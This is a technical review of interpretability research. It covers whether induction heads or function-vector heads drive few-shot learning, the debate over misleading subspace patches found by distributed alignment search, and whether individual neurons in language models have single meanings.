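Crosbie and Shutova ran one test that Yin and Steinhardt did not. They left the induction heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to 1 percent of heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3 percent, nearly as much as removing the heads did. This suggests that the heads' matching pattern matters. However, the block also stopped these heads from attending from the final colon to the labels of earlier examples. A head might need those labels to identify the task even if it does not copy them.

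The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, the right label normally appears among the examples, so a model can benefit from copying it, but the capital-city prompt does not contain its answer, "Cairo". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses ablations to distinguish heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. Without the token-copying heads, models could no longer repeat nonsense and tended to paraphrase sentences instead of quoting them. Removing the meaning-copying heads hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on word-for-word copying.

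### Whether few-shot learning needs induction heads first

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, then gradually lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did.

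Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Alternatively, some heads may do both jobs and score lower on induction as they take on other work. Yin and Steinhardt thought this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly impaired in-context learning. But the stepping-stone account does not explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. They suggested testing that account by suppressing induction heads during training.

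In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model but left out of the loss every token that it could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. This removed 31.7 percent of the training signal and most of the reward for copying. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a normally trained model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5 percent, so the loss of training signal alone did not cause the drop.

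Few-shot learning persisted after the phase change disappeared. On 34 tasks that require the model to generate an answer rather than extract it from the input, the copy-suppressed model averaged 19.5 percent and the normal model 20.6 percent. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples with the right answer, the copy-suppressed model did better, with 22.1 percent against 15.1. Much of the normal model's apparent skill on three sentence-level tasks had come from copying, since its accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 percent once the answer was missing from the examples.

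The token-loss difference was a misleading measure of in-context learning. It worsened while the copy-suppressed model was learning to do few-shot tasks. In the normal model, its sudden jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict.

Function-vector heads still formed in the copy-suppressed model, which is strong evidence that they don't need the usual burst of induction heads first. It doesn't rule out a weaker dependence. The copy-suppressed model still had one head with a high induction score, compared with 12 in the normal model, and it did worse on most tasks whose answers were in the prompt. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

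Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention, adding repeated random sequences to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot accuracy did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple function-like tasks. Removing its top induction heads lowered its score on those tasks by 19.5 percent, while removing random heads lowered it by 4.0 percent. Again, the researchers did not control for function-vector heads.

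### Measurement and mechanism

Most of the disagreement is about how to measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' strongest results use token-loss difference, and by that measure induction heads still matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Those results do not establish the broader claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning, and the controlled ablations contradict it for models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues' claim about small attention-only models stands. Their more tentative claim about large models is narrower than it first appeared, because it applies mainly to predictions that benefit from copying.

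A smaller disagreement about mechanism remains because Yin and Steinhardt's control spares the top function-vector heads, many of which also score fairly high on induction. The result shows that models can do without the other induction heads, but the spared heads may still rely partly on matching and copying. The comparison may also favour function-vector heads slightly, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for their attention on random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

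Redundancy is another complication, because other heads can compensate for the ones removed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small model that could reach 98 percent accuracy with only its strongest induction head. Removing that head lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, because the others compensated. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar problem in larger models. Removing the five strongest induction heads from GPT-2 Large reduced the gain from induction by only 3.6 percent. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, which makes compensation less likely but does not exclude it.

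The evidence in 2022 lacked an ablation in large models that separated induction heads from heads with overlapping roles and measured both few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues could not have excluded function-vector heads, which nobody had yet described, but Crosbie and Shutova could have. The controlled studies by Yin and Steinhardt and by Kapl and colleagues only tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. A test on larger models would also need to block matching in heads that do both jobs, while leaving them able to read the examples' labels.

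## Whether changing a subspace shows that the model uses it

Many attention heads do several jobs, so replacing a head's whole output changes several things at once. Researchers can be more precise by changing an activation only within a subspace, which here means along one direction or a few. If the change makes a model behave as though some property of the input were different, the model seems to represent that property in that subspace.

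Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing a subspace can affect a model's output even if the model does not normally use that subspace, because the change may activate a pathway that is usually inactive. The developers of the main method for finding subspaces rejected the criticism. One of them, Atticus Geiger, co-authored papers on both sides of the argument.

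### Patching along one direction

Let t be the activation on the prompt that a researcher wants to change (the target), and s the activation at the same place on another prompt (the source). To patch along a direction v, which is a vector of length 1, the researcher computes

patched activation = t + (v·s − v·t)v

The dot product v·t measures how far t extends along v. The formula replaces this value with the source's and leaves the part of t at right angles to v unchanged.

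A layer has endless possible directions, so researchers need a way to search them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first proposes an algorithm made of steps, such as checking which of two names came first. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm gives the answer expected if the result of one step came from the source prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction to make patching produce the expected answer as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of patches that produce the expected answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that also learns how many directions the subspace needs.

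In two experiments, DAS found perfect matches for variables that recorded whether two things were equal and whether one word entailed another. Its developers then found that they could break the entailment subspace down into representations of the individual words, so even a perfect score had not established what the subspace represented.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every sentence, but later layers use it, and the model would switch from "is" to "are" if it rose to 1. This layer therefore plays no part in choosing the verb. The model does that elsewhere.

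The target is a singular sentence with activation (−1, 0), and the source is a plural one with activation (1, 0). A researcher patches along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along this direction is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Multiplying the direction by this difference gives (1, 1), and adding that to the target's activation gives (0, 1).

| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Verb |
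|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | is |
| The first number | (1, 0) | is |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | is |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | is |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | are |

Only the diagonal patch changes the verb. It uses the difference in the first number to push the second to a value it never has on a real sentence. Makelov and colleagues call the first number causally disconnected, meaning that no value of it affects the output. They call the second dormant, meaning that swapping its values between real inputs does almost nothing, but some other value would change the output. A search that rewards only the final answer does not penalize such a combination. If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected part, the push on the dormant part is proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, when the two parts have equal weight.

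Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, for three reasons. First, an MLP's second matrix in GPT-2 Small turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the layer's output. Second, when an earlier head passes a signal to a later head through the residual stream, an MLP between them also receives it, so its neurons vary with the signal even if the layer does nothing useful with it. Third, the layer's second matrix can write in the direction that the later head reads.

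### The test on the indirect-object task

Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, where the S-inhibition heads send the name-mover heads a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to look for this position signal in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads and which the original study had found unimportant. They also searched the residual stream just after that layer.

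They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". A successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The first score is the average percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 100 percent makes the two names' logits equal, and a larger one reverses the preference. The second score is the percentage of prompts on which the preference reversed. The test prompts had a sentence template, names, objects and places that were not used in the search.

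| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Prompts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that doesn't affect later layers was removed, and patching all the neurons slightly helped the model to give the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if it doesn't affect the three name movers.

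They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, ran DAS on the resulting neurons, and added the change from that patch to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original MLP direction had. DAS can therefore find a direction that seems to carry the position signal even in a layer that has learned nothing.

### The link to rank-one fact edits

The same problem arises when researchers infer where a fact is stored from being able to edit it. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and used DAS to find a direction for each pair that, when patched, would swap one answer for the other. The patches often worked, but they failed without the disconnected part of the direction, and patching all of the MLP's neurons had little effect.

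They then proved that a weight edit can reproduce any such patch. Let t and s be the neuron activations at the last token of the two subjects, and let W be the MLP's second matrix. Patching along v adds cv to the neurons, where c = v·s − v·t, so the layer's output changes by cWv. A rank-one edit replaces W with W + abᵀ, which changes the output on t by (b·t)a. The two changes are identical if a = cWv and b is any vector with b·t = 1.

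The proof covers only the token that the researchers patched, whereas an edit to the weights affects every token. Makelov and colleagues found that the difference was negligible in practice. They have an approximation, but no proof, for the other direction, from a weight edit to a subspace intervention. In layers 20 to 35 of the 48-layer model, a modified subspace intervention closely matched ROME's edits. Without its disconnected part, the intervention's rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

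This could explain how ROME works in layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact, as Hase and colleagues found. An edit can use a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Geiger had objected to the framing of the first version, and Makelov and his co-authors thanked him for it. Geiger then became a co-author of both the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) and the rebuttal, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The rebuttal disputes both the definition of an illusion and the experiments.

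Wu and colleagues first argue that good explanations also meet the definition of an illusion. They use a toy network from the original paper, which takes in a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third value as the one the network uses, and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusion. The output depends only on the hidden values' component along (0, 2, 1). Keeping only that component of the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5, patching the third value gives 5, while patching with the leftover vector gives 1.8. The effect shrinks by four-fifths, so by this test the third value's direction is an illusion too.

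The drop occurs only because the leftover vector is shorter than 1. It gives 5 again when rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues note that the original code did rescale, and they expect this to strengthen their objection, but in this example rescaling removes the objection. The test still fails to distinguish the two directions. After rescaling, the supposed illusion also keeps its full effect, because this network's output responds to only one direction. Without rescaling, the supposed illusion keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the trusted direction.

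Their more general point, which does not depend on this arithmetic, is that a subspace the model uses may have a disconnected part. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and training does not require that variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. On this view, Makelov and colleagues found a fact about the network's geometry, and the toy network copies its input in two ways at once, as in x − x + x.

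Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden values makes the illusory direction look like the real one. They answer that the equivalent rotation in a language model would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that different components have different functions. They also admit that they have no definition of a true explanation to compare against. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out, and patching one would stop them from cancelling. They consider this unlikely because the same argument would apply to every MLP between two communicating heads, and because random weights give the same result.

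The second set of objections concerns the evidence from real models. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that flips 4.2 percent of answers as a failed search, because they routinely get much higher scores in their own work, including about 85 percent on a reasoning task in the Alpaca model. They also distrust the percentage reduction in logit difference as a measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50 percent, even though the probability has barely changed.

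That example is far from typical. The average logit difference was about 3.3, which makes the right name 27 times as likely as the wrong one. Reducing that difference by 46.7 percent still leaves the right name about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the position signal, so they would not expect any single component to flip the answer alone. Still, a researcher who judged directions by interchange accuracy, as the developers of DAS recommend, would have discarded this one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a patch can mislead than of DAS users having been misled.

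The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, which many directions could do without representing anything general about the facts. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many facts and test on others. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues accept part of this objection, stating that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

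The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about the model. Wu and colleagues repeated the position experiment and got about 70 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. They concluded, like Makelov and colleagues, that this MLP carries hardly any information about position. They also expect the disputed kind of direction to be common in MLPs, and call Makelov and colleagues' paper extremely valuable. Makelov and colleagues never claimed that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability, and they used DAS to find the direction they trusted in the residual stream.

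### Interventions that push activations off their usual range

In the two-number example, the patch produced (0, 1), a pair of values that no sentence would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions commonly have this problem. One of them, Christopher Potts, also co-wrote the DAS paper and the reply.

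Suppose a model's activations for some category fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between activations will eventually produce a point outside the region the activations naturally fill, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured a shift away from natural activations for DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

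A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They built a small circuit with three units that classifies an input as A when the units' total is positive. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. When they added the average difference between the classes to one input from class B, the circuit output "A", as a researcher would hope, but the first two units stayed at zero and the output came entirely from the third.

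Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty did this without lowering interchange accuracy. But a hidden pathway could still be involved when the shift is smaller, and they had no general way to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one.

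Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes activations beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check whether a patch had depended on them.

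DAS readily used the pathways. On prompts where the model must choose "he" or "she", the three more detectable kinds of pathway accounted for 81 to 100 percent of its successes, depending on the model. On subject-verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was 0.2 to 7 percent in GPT-2 Small but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. These patches were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to search. It may well be safer, but searching there does not stop DAS from using a dormant pathway further downstream.

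Measuring how far a patched activation is from natural ones did not expose the problem. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had better results when they reran each patch while holding later MLP neurons within the range seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test was good at picking out successes that depended on the detectable pathways, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

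They then applied the test to the original models, without planted pathways. Of the successful patches made with standard methods, at most 0.8 percent in any model and task appeared to depend heavily on out-of-range neurons. But when they barred DAS from the direction it had already found and from the main direction of variation in the activations, 49 of its 154 successful patches on subject-verb agreement in Qwen appeared to depend heavily on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these candidates, because later layers may compensate when the test restricts earlier ones.

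These low rates support the DAS developers' view of how often ordinary searches go wrong, but only for the cruder kind of hidden pathway. The same test caught 80 to 94 percent of patches that relied on the detectable planted pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those that relied on unusual combinations. It also provides little evidence about directions among an MLP's own neurons, where Makelov and colleagues expect most of the problems.

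### Search methods that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally looks for linear directions, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, also allows non-linear maps between a network and an algorithm. The theory treats a network as carrying out an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and can produce every possible output.

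If a layer's activation still identifies the whole input, a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's answer from it and write back an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map does the computation, so the match between the network's output and the algorithm's is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used an algorithm for the indirect-object task that determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to 100 percent only once the model was fully trained.

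Restricting the search to linear maps therefore rules out many empty matches, but it assumes that models store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, although researchers have found one in small recurrent networks. This is weak support for the assumption, because most searches have used linear maps. Linearity is also not enough, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP was linear. The underlying problem, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally, is that a network and an algorithm can respond identically to matching interventions without this determining where the network represents each variable.

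### Evidence that a subspace is used

To show that a model uses a subspace, researchers need to find components that write to it and components that read from it in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. They measured how much each head and MLP in layers 5 to 8 adds along that direction, and found that only the S-inhibition heads' contributions depended on the order of the names. The layer-8 MLP's contribution depended on the order only when they patched the misleading direction.

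Without using DAS, they calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. In ordinary web text, setting the activation's component along the DAS direction to its average value also changed where the name movers attended. Agreement between two independent methods is better evidence than a high score from either, because a search for any direction that works would be unlikely to find the one that the name movers use.

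Researchers should also control for the search itself by testing the direction on new prompts and running the same search on a network with random weights. If the random network scores about as well, the search can produce that score without anything the model learned in training. They should also check that the patch keeps later activity within its normal range, including in the combinations of neurons that Liu and Chen's test mostly missed.

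A successful subspace patch does not by itself show that the model uses that subspace, since Makelov and colleagues produced a patch with a sizeable effect in a layer of random weights. Researchers still disagree about whether to call such cases "illusions". DAS scores only the final answer and does not check whether the part of the direction that affects the output varies when nobody intervenes. Without that check, high interchange accuracy shows that a subspace can control the behaviour, which may be enough for someone trying to steer a model.

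## Whether a single neuron has a single meaning

A neuron is the simplest subspace to study, because it is a single direction that the network's design already defines. If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could explain a network by labelling its neurons one at a time. Early studies of image networks found neurons with clear labels, but work between 2021 and 2023 led much of the field to conclude that such labels were unreliable, especially in language models. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that most neurons are understandable after all.

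### Labels from the strongest examples

To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large collection of inputs through the network, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what these have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for each sentence. They treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. The meaning of neuron 221 seemed obvious until they changed the dataset:

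| Source of the sentences | What neuron 221's top sentences share |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date |
| Novels | A character takes out an object |

Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 14 percent of the random selections. Across four datasets, two of them from Wikipedia, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions had patterns in 82 percent of sets, about the same as neurons.

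The patterns were mostly real, but they came from how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different group in each dataset. Annotators also read some patterns into the sentences, since the most generous annotator found almost three times as many per set as the strictest.

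Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. They sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs in any one dataset and for 1.9 percent in all four. By chance, almost no pairs would show this pattern in all four. Looking at the ten most activating sentences from a single dataset is a poor way to find such directions.

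The 768 numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, though, while most later work is on MLP neurons. An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the labelling method than against the claim that a single MLP neuron has a single meaning.

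### Explanations written and scored by GPT-4

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) automated the labelling of neurons and produced explanations for about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht describe in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), an explainer model is given token sequences with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description. GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

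In a summary that AI Singapore republished as *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), OpenAI said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans'. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high scorers. Three of the five researchers had also developed DAS. For each description, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it, put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and checked whether the description covered it. This gave two measures:

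precision = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all fitting strings

recall = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all strings that activate the neuron

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A description can be this inaccurate and still score well because of the choice of examples. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake costs nothing unless "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

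1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5 percent

The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of its predictions are wrong. The OpenAI team knew that explanations tended to be too broad, and the paper credits Leo Gao with noticing this first.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which made their scoring strict in one respect. Ignoring faint activations would probably have raised recall, but it could only have lowered precision, because fewer of the strings that fit the explanation would have counted as activating the neuron.

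They also used activation patching to test whether the described neurons affect the model's output. If a neuron carries the year, for example, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. On tasks such as unit conversion and verb tense, they patched groups of neurons whose explanations scored best for the relevant concept. For most tasks, this worked no better than patching random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, and in the first layer the top 20 percent of these accounted for 80 percent of the effect. So some neurons did carry the concepts, but the explanations were poor at identifying them. No single neuron was enough to change the answer on any task.

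Vague wording was part of the problem. More than 30 percent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

### Superposition

These failures could be explained either by bad labels or by many neurons having no single meaning. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a reason why training might produce such neurons. Through what they call superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if few features are present at the same time.

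Their toy model compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the smallest case, the model stores two features in one number by subtracting the second from the first, so W = (1, −1), with b at zero:

| Features | Stored number | Before ReLU | Recovered |
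|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

Recovery fails only when both features are present. If each appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one in ten thousand, so storing a second feature is worth the occasional error. When features are common, errors are too frequent, and the trained model keeps only the most important features. As features become rarer, the model first stores pairs in opposite directions, as in this example, and then uses more complicated arrangements.

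If real networks use superposition on a large scale, each neuron helps represent many unrelated features, and labeling the neuron reveals little about any of them. Researchers would first have to find the direction that represents each feature, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* also quotes Neel Nanda's glossary, which states that superposition implies polysemantic neurons but that polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. For example, two features could lie diagonally across two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

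### The return to neurons

Neurons began to look like better units of analysis in January 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued for neurons much more broadly. Cammarata had started OpenAI's explanation project and, with Chris Olah, had found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in image networks.

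That circuit seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons, and later neurons seemed able to recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls this a misreading, because no later neuron reads that combination. The network, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated things either. This is evidence against superposition in that network, since having fewer neurons should have forced more unrelated features together.

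Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". About 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Neurons in models like Qwen multiply two numbers together and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A negative activation adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. Treating the signs separately is reasonable because later layers can distinguish them. But a neuron that was positive for cats and negative for cars would count as two poles with one job each, and so would the stored number in the superposition example above. Many neurons could therefore have two meanings even if the 90 percent figure is correct.

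"One main job" is also a broad category. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These count as offshoots of one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how far down the weak activations a researcher looks and on what counts as one thing. He considers why things share a neuron more important than the percentages.

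Only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure. The 90 percent figure came from a newer model, better tools and a different definition, so the increase doesn't show how much neurons themselves have changed. Architecture probably explains some of the increase, because OpenAI had already found that changing the activation function raised explanation scores.

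### Roles and outputs instead of top examples

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present Goodfire's technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trace which earlier components drive a neuron and how later ones use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it resemble each other. They then group the neuron's activations into "modes" by these roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. They agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

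AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team then tested. A judge model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions also helped produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

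The simulation test improves on the 2023 work because it checks the effect on the model's predictions. The 95 percent figure is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. The explanation "days of the week" would separate passages containing "Wednesday" from random ones even if the neuron ignored "Thursday".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description based on its activations does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

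They translated each neuron's output into words with the J-lens, which averages the effect of small changes in a layer's activations over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, so individual readings may be wrong. The 1 percent figure also concerns a narrower question than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues asked. A neuron always adds the same vector, whether scaled up, scaled down or reversed, so its output is bound to be more uniform than its inputs.

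### Replies to Goodfire

Two replies on the forum LessWrong question how far Goodfire's results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) returns to the problem from 2021, asking which texts the results came from, and proposes testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The post includes no experiments, but a label that fails on unusual text would be of little use for predicting unexpected behaviour.

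inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested Goodfire's claim that few neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues had kept the strongest 7.8 percent of neurons on each token and zeroed the rest, which raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and they left one MLP that is always active untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that one too, the share kept was about 18 percent.

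The reply also reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The reply does not test this in Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token.

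These counts do not contradict the 90 percent estimate, because each of 286,000 neurons could still have a single meaning. But they weaken the hope that such neurons would make a large model easy to understand. A separate labelling study is planned to test the estimate itself.

### Meaning as input and meaning as effect

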